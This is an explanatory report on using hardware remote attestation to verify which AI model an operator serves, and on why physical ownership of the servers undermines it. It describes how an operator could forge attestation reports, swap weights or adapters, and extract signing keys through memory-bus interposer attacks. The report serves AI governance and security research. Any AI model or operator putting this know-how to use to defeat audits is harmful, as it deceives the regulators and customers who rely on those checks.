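# Verifying an AI operator who physically owns the confidential computing hardware

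## What an attestation report says about the model being served

In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check that software without trusting the machine's operators. It is part of confidential computing, a set of features that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build into server chips to protect a program and its data from the machine's own administrators. Cloud customers use it mainly for privacy, but AI governance researchers think outsiders could also use it to confirm which AI model a company is serving.

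Suppose an auditor tests a language model for dangerous abilities, approves it, and records a hash of its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Months later, the auditor wants to know whether the company running the machines (the operator) still uses that file to answer its customers. The operator may have moved to a newer, unexamined model, fine-tuned the old one, or rounded the weights to fewer bits to save money. The auditor could not tell from the answers alone. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models inside protected hardware, points out that test scores already vary widely between providers of nominally the same model, and that customers have no guarantee that a provider runs the weights it names. A regulator or treaty inspector would face the same problem, so "verifier" here means any of the three.

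A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a file of several hundred gigabytes. But the operator also knows the hash, so a server can send it back while running something else. The hash counts as evidence only if it comes from a component that took part in loading the file and that the operator cannot reprogram, most obviously the processor.

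### What the processor isolates and measures

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine into virtual machines, and whoever controls it can read all of their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and the TEE can produce a signed proof of the code it runs. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. They had tight memory limits and needed specially written software, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). A confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, inside the TEE, so ordinary inference software can run there. In both Intel's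 version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor cannot access.

Isolation by itself tells a verifier nothing about what is inside. For that the processor takes measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings as they load. On TDX, according to Intel's module specification of September 2025, the contents of the virtual machine's initial memory go into one SHA-384 hash, in chunks of 256 bytes together with their addresses. The result, called MRTD, is final before the machine starts. In practice it covers the virtual firmware, the small program that boots everything else. Later software goes into four further registers, the RTMRs, which start at zero and change in only one way:

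RTMR (new) = SHA-384( RTMR (old) ‖ x )

Here x is the hash of the next item and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Every new value depends on all the earlier ones, so software can add to the record but cannot remove anything from it. A tampered kernel cannot erase the record of its own loading if the firmware measured it first.

### From Intel's root certificate to the report

The measurements need a signature that a verifier can check without already knowing the signer's key. The signer uses a private key to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a public key and a statement about its owner, signed with someone else's private key. Certificates can therefore form a chain, and the verifier needs to know only the public key at the top in advance.

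Intel holds the root key at the top of the TDX certificate chain. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) expects the verifier's software to have the matching certificate built in or to obtain it through a separate secure channel. Taking the certificate from the operator would defeat the purpose, since anyone can generate a root and a full chain beneath it in a few seconds.

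Intel's root authority signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs a certificate for each platform's provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel describes this key as unique to a processor package or platform and its firmware version, and rooted in the chip's fuses. Only the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel-written program that runs inside an SGX enclave on the operator's machine, can produce the key. Intel learns of the machine through registration. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the machine's firmware prepares a manifest of the installed processors, with their shared platform keys encrypted for Intel's server, and Intel issues the certificate if it recognises the processors as genuine. Anyone who swaps a processor has to register the platform again.

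The Quoting Enclave, another Intel-written program on the same machine, signs reports with an attestation key rather than the PCK. The attestation key is the private half of a random key pair that the Quoting Enclave generates when it first runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that the Provisioning Certification Enclave confirms locally that the request comes from the Quoting Enclave, then signs the public half with the PCK.

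The last link in the chain is the report, which software inside the virtual machine requests, supplying 64 bytes of its choice in a field called REPORTDATA. The processor adds the measurements, the versions of its firmware and of the TDX software, and the virtual machine's settings, then authenticates the contents with a code computed from a key that never leaves the processor. Because an outsider lacks that key and cannot check the code, the Quoting Enclave has the processor check it, then signs the contents with the attestation key. Intel calls the signed result a quote; the general term is attestation report. *SoK* (2025) lists the certificates for the attestation key and the PCK among its contents, so the verifier receives most of the chain along with the report. Newer Intel platforms offer a second route, in which a dedicated security engine certifies the attestation key and a special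 virtual machine does the signing, but the private key is still on the operator's premises.

A verifier uses the report's 64 free bytes, called REPORTDATA, to check that the report is current. It sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and checks that the number appears there. Without a nonce, the operator could save one accurate report, reinstall the machine and keep presenting the old report for months. The virtual machine can also tie the report to its network connection by hashing the nonce together with the public key that protects the connection and putting the hash in REPORTDATA. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that this prevents a relay, in which a dishonest server forwards the verifier's request to an honest one and returns the answer as its own.

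### AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs

AMD's chain is shorter. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for a key that each chip derives from its own secret and its firmware versions. A small security processor on the chip signs reports directly with this derived key, without a quoting program, so the derived key is the attestation key on AMD machines. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) lists the fields that matter: MEASUREMENT for the initial memory, REPORT_DATA for a value that the virtual machine supplies, and HOST_DATA for a value that the host sets at launch. For software that loads later, SEV-SNP relies on a virtual security chip inside the virtual machine, at a privilege level that the guest operating system cannot reach.

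A large model does its arithmetic on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware that CPU measurements don't cover. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore issue their own attestation reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the design, describes a chain of five certificates, an attestation key that the GPU derives from a fused secret, and 64 measurement records that the verifier compares with a list of approved values. These records cover firmware and settings but not the model's weights, which the GPU handles as ordinary data.

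The CPU side has to link the weights to their hash. The confidential virtual machine reads the weights, checks them and sends them to the GPU in encrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement as two TEEs with a secure channel between them. Software in the virtual machine should also require the GPU's report before sending the GPU anything, although that report does not link the GPU to a particular machine.

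### How the weight hash gets into the measurement

The virtual machine loads the weights after it boots, from a disk that the operator controls, so a measurement of the boot cannot include them directly. Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, instead measures the expected hash of the weights and the code that enforces it.

The hash is the root of a Merkle tree. Modelwrap packs the weights into a read-only disk image, cuts the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then packs those hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes the new blocks, and repeats until one hash remains. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks at the bottom and four levels of hashes above them. The tree lets the computer check any block on its own, using only the few hashes on the path to the root. One hash of the whole file would identify the model just as well but wouldn't allow this. The tree adds about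 0.8% to the size of the image, because every 4,096 bytes of data need a 32-byte hash.

The root hash goes on the kernel's command line, the settings that a Linux kernel receives at boot, and the measurement covers that line. A standard part of the kernel called dm-verity reads the root hash from there and checks every block that the inference server requests from the disk. If a block does not match, the read fails. Because the kernel does the checking, the inference server needs no changes. Android phones have checked their system partitions this way since 2013.

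So the report contains a measurement of a system that cannot read altered weights from that disk, not a direct measurement of the weights. The verifier also has to read the rest of the measured software to determine whether the system could fetch other weights from elsewhere, such as over the network.

*Intel TDX Demystified* places the kernel and its boot parameters in RTMR[1], outside MRTD. The root hash is on the kernel command line, so a verifier that compared only MRTD would accept a machine with any root hash, and therefore any model.

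Tinfoil found that verification makes loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed because dm-verity no longer compares them with the root hash. Their integrity then depends on the measured software not changing them and on the isolation of the virtual machine and the GPU.

Other designs put the digest into the report itself. In Imamura's version, an open-source server covered by the measurement computes the digest of the weights it loads and writes it into REPORT_DATA or a runtime register. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and signs the digest together with the verifier's nonce. One image can then serve many models, and the verifier can identify the loaded model from its digest. But the program must hash the same bytes that it uses, because if it hashes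 the file on disk and then reads the disk again to load the model, a malicious host can swap the contents in between. Tinfoil raises this objection against schemes that only check a signature after download.

A more ordinary failure occurs when the measurement omits a setting that changes the model's behaviour. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can cause them. For a model audit, the most worrying case is probably an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model. An inference server that takes an adapter's location from an unmeasured argument could load the audited file, with every block verified, and still behave like a different model. *Trusted Model Environment* avoids this for its own adapter by including the adapter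 in the digest.

### From the recorded hash to an accepted report

To verify a model served on a TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU, the auditor has to prepare while they still have the weights. For a 183-gigabyte model, the size of GPT-OSS-120B in Tinfoil's benchmark, building the Modelwrap image takes about four minutes and yields the root hash. A plain SHA-256 of the file would not work for this setup, because it differs from the root hash and converting one into the other requires the file.

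The auditor then reviews the source code of everything else in the virtual machine, from the firmware to the inference server's launch settings. They build the image with the root hash on its command line and compute the MRTD and RTMR values that the finished system should produce. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical binary. If it isn't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, which is slower and less certain. The auditor stores the expected values along with the root certificates of Intel and NVIDIA.

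Seven months later the verifier's software opens a connection to the operator's service, sends a fresh nonce and receives the reports of the CPU and the GPU. It then checks that:

1. the certificates in the CPU's report lead, signature by signature, to the stored copy of Intel's root;
2. none of them appears on the revocation lists that Intel publishes for keys it no longer trusts;
3. the program that holds the attestation key is Intel's genuine Quoting Enclave, in a current version;
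4. the attestation key's signature fits the contents of the report;
5. the processor's microcode and the TDX software are recent enough to have no known holes;
6. the debug bit in the virtual machine's attributes is off, since with debugging on, as QEMU's documentation on OpenBMC's site explains, the host can get at its private memory;
7. REPORTDATA equals the hash of the nonce and of the public key at the other end of this connection;
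8. MRTD equals the expected value, so the firmware is the one that the auditor reviewed;
9. the RTMRs equal the expected values, which fixes the kernel, the inference server and the command line with its root hash;
10. the GPU's report leads to NVIDIA's root, contains the right nonce, shows confidential mode switched on and matches the approved firmware values.

Intel lets each verifier decide which checks to make, so a careless one can skip the debug bit and still call the report valid. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured the whole exchange at about 1.2 seconds for a TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU, over 100 repetitions, which is fast enough for a verifier to repeat it at every connection. Intel's revocation lists expire only after 30 days, so a verifier that relies on a stored copy may go on accepting a key for weeks after Intel has revoked it.

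If all ten checks pass and no one has extracted the processor's secrets, the verifier is connected to a virtual machine that was built from the reviewed source, runs on genuine hardware, and can load only the audited weights. The verifier learns nothing about any other machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with a different model alongside the first. A customer gets the auditor's assurance only if the customer's own software runs the same checks, as the apps of some private AI services already do.

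The customer also learns less than the auditor from an accepted report. Imamura stresses that a digest is only an identifier, so an unchanged root hash shows people who never saw the weights that the model has stayed the same, but not what the model is. The auditor can link the hash to test results. Secret server software is harder to verify because its measurements are also just identifiers. Imamura proposes compiling and auditing the code inside separate TEEs that run public software and sign statements linking the secret source code to the binary and the audit results. An auditor allowed to examine the weights could probably read the server code on the same terms, which would be simpler.

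### Secrecy and integrity

Confidential computing is meant to provide both secrecy, which means nobody outside the TEE can read the data inside, and integrity, which means the code that runs is the code that was measured. Commercial customers mostly buy it for secrecy, but secrecy requires integrity, because even perfect memory encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the TEE sends it elsewhere.

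An audit, by contrast, loses nothing if the operator can read the model and every conversation in the virtual machine's memory, as long as the operator cannot change them. The operator usually owns the weights and has every right to read them. Customers' prompts deserve protection, but leaking them would not make the auditor's answer wrong.

All the CPU-side checks rely on a signature made with the attestation key, and that signature is evidence only while nobody can make it outside the Quoting Enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the private attestation key has not leaked. A cloud customer has some reason to accept that guarantee, but in the audit the provider is the company under examination. That company also owns the machine that holds the key, and the chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

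An operator who got hold of the key would not have to defeat anything else on the CPU's side. It could copy the expected MRTD and RTMR values from an old, honest report, insert the new nonce and the hash of its own connection key, and sign. The forged report would be correct in every field, whatever model was answering. Gloria Z notes that the forger would no longer need the chip. The operator could also cheat by tampering with the memory of a running virtual machine, but it would have to do so on every machine that serves the wrong model, whereas one stolen key can sign for all of them. Only the revocation lists could stop the forgery, and Intel can add a key to them only after someone discovers the theft.

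## Why an audit reverses the usual threat model

A chip maker's threat model lists the attackers its product should stop and those it does not try to stop. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all publish threat models for their confidential computing features, and each excludes at least some attacks by a person who can open the machine. Most customers can accept that exclusion, but it is a serious gap in an audit of the machine's owner, because nobody is better placed to open the machine.

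### What the chip makers leave out

Intel (2026) rates the memory protection in two modes of TDX separately against software and physical attacks. Logical integrity mode encrypts memory and marks which parts belong to a confidential virtual machine. Cryptographic integrity mode, which only some processors offer, adds a short authentication code to every 64 bytes so the processor can detect altered data.

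| What the memory protection preserves | Software attack, either mode | Physical attack, logical mode | Physical attack, cryptographic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | yes | partly | partly |
| Integrity | yes | no | partly |
| Freshness | yes | no | no |

Freshness is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. Secrecy is only partial because Intel uses deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A thief who sees the encrypted memory once learns little, but someone who watches it change can recognise repeated values and build a dictionary of them.

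Intel has kept to these limits as attacks have appeared. Intel (2025) responded to two research teams that had attacked SGX with an interposer, a small circuit between a processor and its memory. Intel accepted that the methods could reach attestation keys, but it placed them outside the scope of its memory encryption and planned no CVE, the public identifier usually given to a security flaw. When researchers extended one of the attacks to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel advised anyone relying on a report to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

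AMD (2020) excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine from SEV-SNP's threat model because they are complex and need "a significant level of local access and resources". The model does assume that the host's firmware, the hypervisor, the device drivers and the other virtual machines are malicious and may be working together. SEV-SNP also blocks cold-boot attacks, in which someone analyses memory chips offline. In two later notices, AMD declined to offer a fix and referred to the 2020 threat model. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* concerns attackers with access to the motherboard, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) concerns the DDR5 attack. In slides from 2021, AMD recommended SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". That recommendation is too broad, because the same slides limit the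 physical protection to offline attacks.

NVIDIA's documents differ on whether physical attacks are in scope. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) put "basic" physical attacks in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope, and they promise that interposers on the PCIe link or on DDR memory cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, an undated page of product documentation, excludes all physical attacks.

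Solid engineering supports the promise about PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. The GPU encrypts that traffic with a value that changes for every message, so repeated messages look different and a recorded message fails if someone resends it. The promise about DDR memory is weaker, because Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of the host's memory to the CPU's maker, and Intel and AMD both exclude the attack. Hopper servers with eight GPUs don't encrypt traffic between the GPUs, but the newer Blackwell GPUs do.

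### Who guards the building

These exclusions suit the customer that the chip makers have in mind. AMD describes a company that rents virtual machines and wants to keep its data from the cloud's administrators and from bugs in the cloud's software. The processor protects the data from the hypervisor and anyone who logs in with administrator rights, while the cloud company stops outsiders from entering the data centre and probing the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry and vetted technicians as measures that a secure system already has before confidential computing is added. The cloud company also has no obvious reason to physically attack its own customer's server, and would lose a great deal of business if it did.

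In an audit, the suspect is the operator, which also guards the building. AMD leaves out bus attacks because they require local access and resources. That reason doesn't apply here, since the operator has both. It can take a server out of its rack without explaining why, buy spare processors of the same type to practise on, and work on the attack for months.

The audit also changes who controls the software inside the TEE. NVIDIA describes a deployment with separate parties: a model provider that owns the weights, a platform operator that runs the hosts, an enterprise that owns the data, and an authority that releases decryption keys only to software with a valid attestation report. None of them has to trust the others with its secrets, and the operator only has to launch the service correctly and keep it running. In an audit, one company may be the model provider, the platform operator and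 the key authority at once. AMD treats the virtual machine as fully trusted, but in an audit the company under suspicion also wrote the software that runs in it. The auditor can check that software by reviewing its source code, but the review doesn't show what the operator does to the machine that runs it.

All three companies leave the operator free to switch off a machine or refuse to start it. A cloud customer may care a lot about this exclusion, but it does little harm to an audit, because an auditor who receives no report at least knows that it is missing.

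### Five premises behind a valid report

A valid report shows that somebody with a certified key signed certain values. To conclude that users get the audited weights, a verifier also has to accept five premises:

1. Only genuine processors hold attestation keys.
2. The processor records what it loads and preserves it while it runs.
3. The machine that the report describes is the machine that answers the connection.
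4. No other machine answers customers.
5. The chip maker certifies only genuine processors.

Physical ownership threatens the claim about attestation keys most directly. On Intel machines, the Quoting Enclave keeps its key in ordinary memory chips, with encryption that Intel says only partly protects the key's secrecy against a physical attacker. Anyone who steals the key can forge a whole report.

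The processor's record has a different weakness, because a measurement describes software only at the moment it loads. In logical integrity mode, Intel does not guarantee integrity if someone later alters memory from outside the chip, and it does not guarantee in either mode that memory will return the latest value. If an owner managed to change the inference server's code in memory, the measurement would still describe the original code.

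The link between the report and the connection also depends on a secret, the private half of the connection key, which stays in the virtual machine's memory. With a copy of this key, the operator could let the honest machine produce genuine reports with fresh nonces while answering from another machine. An audit therefore requires keeping this key of a few dozen bytes secret from the operator, even though the operator is allowed to read the model.

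The operator owns the network, so it could route only the auditor to the attested machine and send customers to a different one, without any physical attack. If every customer's software required an attestation report, the operator would again need to forge one. Otherwise, the verifier needs some way to account for all the machines and traffic in the building, which no processor can report on.

Owning a server does not give the operator control of Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's root keys, so physical ownership threatens the certification of genuine processors less than it threatens any other premise. The reliability of that certification depends on the chip maker's own security and on whether a government could force the company to sign a false certificate.

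### Four kinds of operator

The easiest case is a provider that advertises a well-known model but serves a cheaper one to cut costs. If customers don't check attestation reports, the provider can answer them from an unattested machine and has no reason to attack a processor. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states, and expects commercial actors mostly to exploit weak firmware and flawed checking logic. Attestation should stop most such providers if customers' software enforces it and a physical attack costs more than the cheaper model saves.

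A rogue employee may have better access to the hardware but acts alone or nearly so. Suppose a technician wants to load an adapter that makes the model leak certain customers' data. The company is a victim, so it has a strong reason to help the verifier. It can run the same checks on its own machines, put cameras in the server rooms and require two people for any repair. This is close to the situation chip makers designed for, because an honest party still guards the building.

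That help disappears when the company acts as a whole. Its managers might want to release a new model without waiting for an audit, or keep using one that the regulator has rejected. The same managers control the cameras, the repair logs and the purchase of spare processors. In Ansari's scheme, such a company has the motives of a commercial actor and at least the means of a well-resourced non-state actor. Ansari thinks actors with those means could use equipment that anyone can buy to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or to corrupt a check by disturbing its voltage. Security researchers would call the company a covert adversary, meaning that it gains from cheating only if it isn't caught. It can therefore spend heavily on an attack that leaves no trace, but the risk of leaving a visible trace might be enough to deter it.

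A company backed by a state has more resources for an attack. It could open a chip in a laboratory, place probes on the circuits or rewire them with an ion beam. The state could also tamper with chips during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers the more serious danger. If the state can influence the chip maker, it may be able to obtain false certificates without opening a chip.

Ansari is somewhat reassured that laboratory attacks don't scale, since probing thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. This argument works well for mechanisms that limit what each chip can do, but it is much weaker for attestation, where the operator may need only one key to sign reports for a whole fleet. It is somewhat stronger if the verifier accepts reports only from processors it has listed in advance and detects when one key signs for too many machines.

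Researchers disagree about how well the hardware should resist a state. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think that protection against tampering may have to withstand attackers including states. Ansari would accept hardware that shows evidence of tampering when inspectors check it later, as in nuclear verification. He rates remote attestation as near-term where it builds on commercial TEEs, but thinks it needs research where it must resist an adversary with physical access to the machine.

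### Whether whistleblowers and reputation are enough

A company might object that these checks are unnecessary because it would never get away with cheating. Engineers would have to deploy the unapproved model, and any of them could tell the regulator or the press. If the company were caught forging audit evidence, it would lose customers and probably face worse penalties than for the original breach.

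A large and lasting deception would need many people to maintain it, but smaller ones need fewer accomplices. Rounding the weights or adding an adapter is routine work, and an engineer who did it would recognise a violation only if they knew which hash the auditor had approved. Stealing a key could take a handful of people and one server. A company's reputation suffers only after somebody discovers the deception.

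A lack of complaints also doesn't show an outsider that a company is honest, because loyal staff at a dishonest company may stay silent too. O'Gara and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma in which developers who suspect their competitors of breaking the rules fear falling behind if they comply themselves, so everyone races. An honest company's reputation may not reassure a rival company, and is even less likely to reassure a rival government. A state can also threaten potential whistleblowers or classify the whole project.

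Whistleblowers and reputation probably add a good deal of deterrence when the operator is a private company in a country that protects whistleblowers, especially if attacking the hardware would involve many employees. They add much less when a state backs the company. A verifier should treat them as incentives for the company to behave, not as evidence that it did.

### A test case: Attestable Audits

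The most complete attempt to run an AI audit on TEEs is a University of Cambridge prototype described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025). It is meant to let a company prove its model's test results without showing the auditor the model's weights or seeing the auditor's questions, which the company could otherwise train the model to answer.

The company and the auditor each check an attestation report from a fresh TEE. The company then encrypts the weights for that TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. It signs the result together with hashes of the weights, code and questions, and the signed statement goes into a public log. Later, a TEE that serves customers fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights the company loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one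 in the statement. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the audit result and the customer's prompt. A customer who gets a harmful reply could take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Before the audit, the company can optionally compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the company could then serve the full model based on the compressed model's audit. That seems too generous, because a hash can prove that one model came from another but not that they behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed model correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full model, though some of the gap comes from a different context size.

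The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, the TEE on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits. Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPU cores. The researchers sent 500 prompts per test to each of four set-ups and measured the speed of the model's output in tokens, or word fragments.

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
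|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on the same number of cores, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It slowed the model by only a tenth. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Schnabl and colleagues give this ratio as 21.7, a figure that compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU. Most of the difference comes from the CPU and would disappear with a GPU that supports confidential computing, for which they expect an overhead as small as five times. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, a test of a few hundred prompts is affordable, but serving customers at that price and at two tokens a second is not realistic.

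Schnabl and colleagues count physical attackers as in scope, including ones who take snapshots of memory or restore an older state of the virtual machine, and they rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop them. This may do little harm in their prototype, because the company under audit rents its machine from Amazon, which guards the building, and they say that everyone has to trust AWS. But they also describe the design as compatible with TDX and SEV-SNP. If the audited company owned those servers, the same protocol would assume a protection that Intel and AMD decline to promise, and that AMD had already excluded five years before the paper appeared.

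They also suggest running every step on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which to trust. This would help against a flaw in one maker's design but weaken secrecy, since one broken TEE could leak the weights. It would help less against an owner with an interposer, because the same researchers reported the DDR5 attack to both Intel and AMD.

### What the law asks for

AI laws so far mainly require companies to produce documents and reports. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked, and the UK's voluntary evaluations all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power used in training, with no independent technical way to check them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious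 incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can meet such requirements without proving which weights were used to answer a particular customer.

Illinois comes closer with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask which model the company serves, and might well accept attestation reports as part of the answer. But the audit requirement doesn't oblige the company to prove each day between audits that the model hasn't changed.

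*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems, so legislators could hardly have relied on a finished method. Schnabl and colleagues propose that future laws endorse techniques like theirs, partly because developers would then bear the cost instead of regulators. Such a law would need to specify who may physically control the machines. Otherwise, a developer could comply by submitting valid reports from servers on its own premises.

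## How physical access defeats encrypted memory and forges reports

A verifier who accepts a valid report assumes that only genuine processors hold attestation keys and that a processor preserves its record of the software it loaded. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four physical attacks that test these assumptions. Each uses an interposer and needs at most about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic between processor and memory, and they succeed because the encryption is deterministic. Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with that traffic, and they succeed because the processor can't detect when memory returns the wrong data, as long as that data also decrypts.

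### What repeated ciphertexts give away

Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to the same memory address, and an eavesdropper records the encrypted traffic. With invented four-character ciphertexts, the recording might look like this:

| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 8F2C | 8F2C |
| second | 1 | 41D7 | 41D7 |
| third | 0 | 8F2C | B09E |

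In the deterministic column, the third ciphertext equals the first, so the eavesdropper knows the first value has returned. An eavesdropper who also knows that the program only writes 0 or 1, and that it began with 0, can work out all three values without the key. Randomised encryption mixes a fresh number into every write, which hides the repeat.

Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which mixes in the memory address but nothing that changes over time, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes this choice to speed, because the encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of memory traffic per second. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel accepted deterministic encryption to raise protected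 memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so the weaker encryption also makes it practical to run one inside a TEE.

An eavesdropper can build a dictionary of ciphertexts only where a program handles a small number of possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes of arbitrary data can take far too many values to list. But the software that makes digital signatures, which attestation depends on, handles data with few enough possible values for a dictionary to cover.

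### From a dictionary to a signing key

Intel's quoting software signs reports with ECDSA, a standard signature method. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret random number k and derives a public number r from it. It then computes a second public number:

s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who receives the signature knows every quantity in the equation except k and d. The method is secure as long as both stay secret, but someone who learns k can rearrange the equation and solve for the private key:

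d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n

At 256 bits, k is far too long to guess. But the signer must multiply a point on an elliptic curve by k to get r, and fast software does this a few bits at a time. It first fills a small table with a precomputed result for each possible group of bits, then works through k and fetches the matching entry for each group. If the groups have four bits, the software makes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries.

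That set is small enough for a dictionary. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched the fetched values against them to recover k group by group. They needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an Intel key.

Programmers can defend cryptographic code against attackers who share the processor by writing it in constant time, so that neither its running time nor the memory addresses it uses depend on the key. Constant-time code doesn't stop this attack, because the values it handles still repeat.

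### Stolen Intel keys

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the first of these attacks, WireTap. As Keysight describes it, they put a passive interposer in an Intel server with DDR4 memory, slowed the memory down and recorded its traffic with a logic analyser, an instrument that captures electrical signals. The set-up cost about $1,000. They used it to extract the attestation key of the machine's Quoting Enclave, which let them forge reports that no verifier could distinguish from genuine ones. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, extracting the key took 45 minutes or less.

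WireTap worked only against SGX on DDR4 machines. On October 22, 2025, Keysight wrote that the attack did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. Intel and AMD published their notices about TEE.fail six days later.

TEE.fail extends the WireTap attack to DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, including outdated logic analysers not designed for DDR5. Earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, and some companies that rely on TEEs had argued that physical attacks were realistic only in expensive laboratories. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

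Chuang and colleagues also extracted a more valuable key than WireTap did, the PCK, which certifies the Quoting Enclave's attestation key. With it, they could generate their own attestation keys on an ordinary computer and certify them as if they came from Intel's program. The machine they took the PCK from had the status UpToDate, which means that Intel's checks found nothing to correct in its firmware or settings. Reports they signed with the stolen key therefore had the same fully trusted status, although no TEE was involved.

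An auditor's software would accept such a report because the certificates chain to Intel's root, the revocation lists don't include the key, and the versions are current. Checking that a genuine Quoting Enclave holds the attestation key doesn't help either, because the evidence for that is a signature by the PCK.

Chuang and colleagues tried their forgeries on deployed services. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could read the service's secret configuration and trade ahead of its users undetected. The researchers also ran GPU workloads outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer.

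Better protection for Intel's own signing programs would not be enough. In an attack on Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, the researchers bypassed those programs and read a key directly from the application's enclave. They used it to get the master key that the whole network shared. An inference server under audit has a similar secret, the private key that protects its connections.

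### What TEE.fail achieved on AMD

AMD had already tried to prevent attacks that use repeated ciphertexts. Its Zen 5 server processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature works against software but not against an interposer, which reads the traffic on the wires. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even though it used constant-time signing code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

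The AMD result is weaker than the Intel one because these keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine and did not include the attestation key that AMD's security processor uses to sign reports. An operator could use the attack to steal a connection key and impersonate an attested server, but not to sign a report with measurements of its choice.

### Data that decrypts but is wrong

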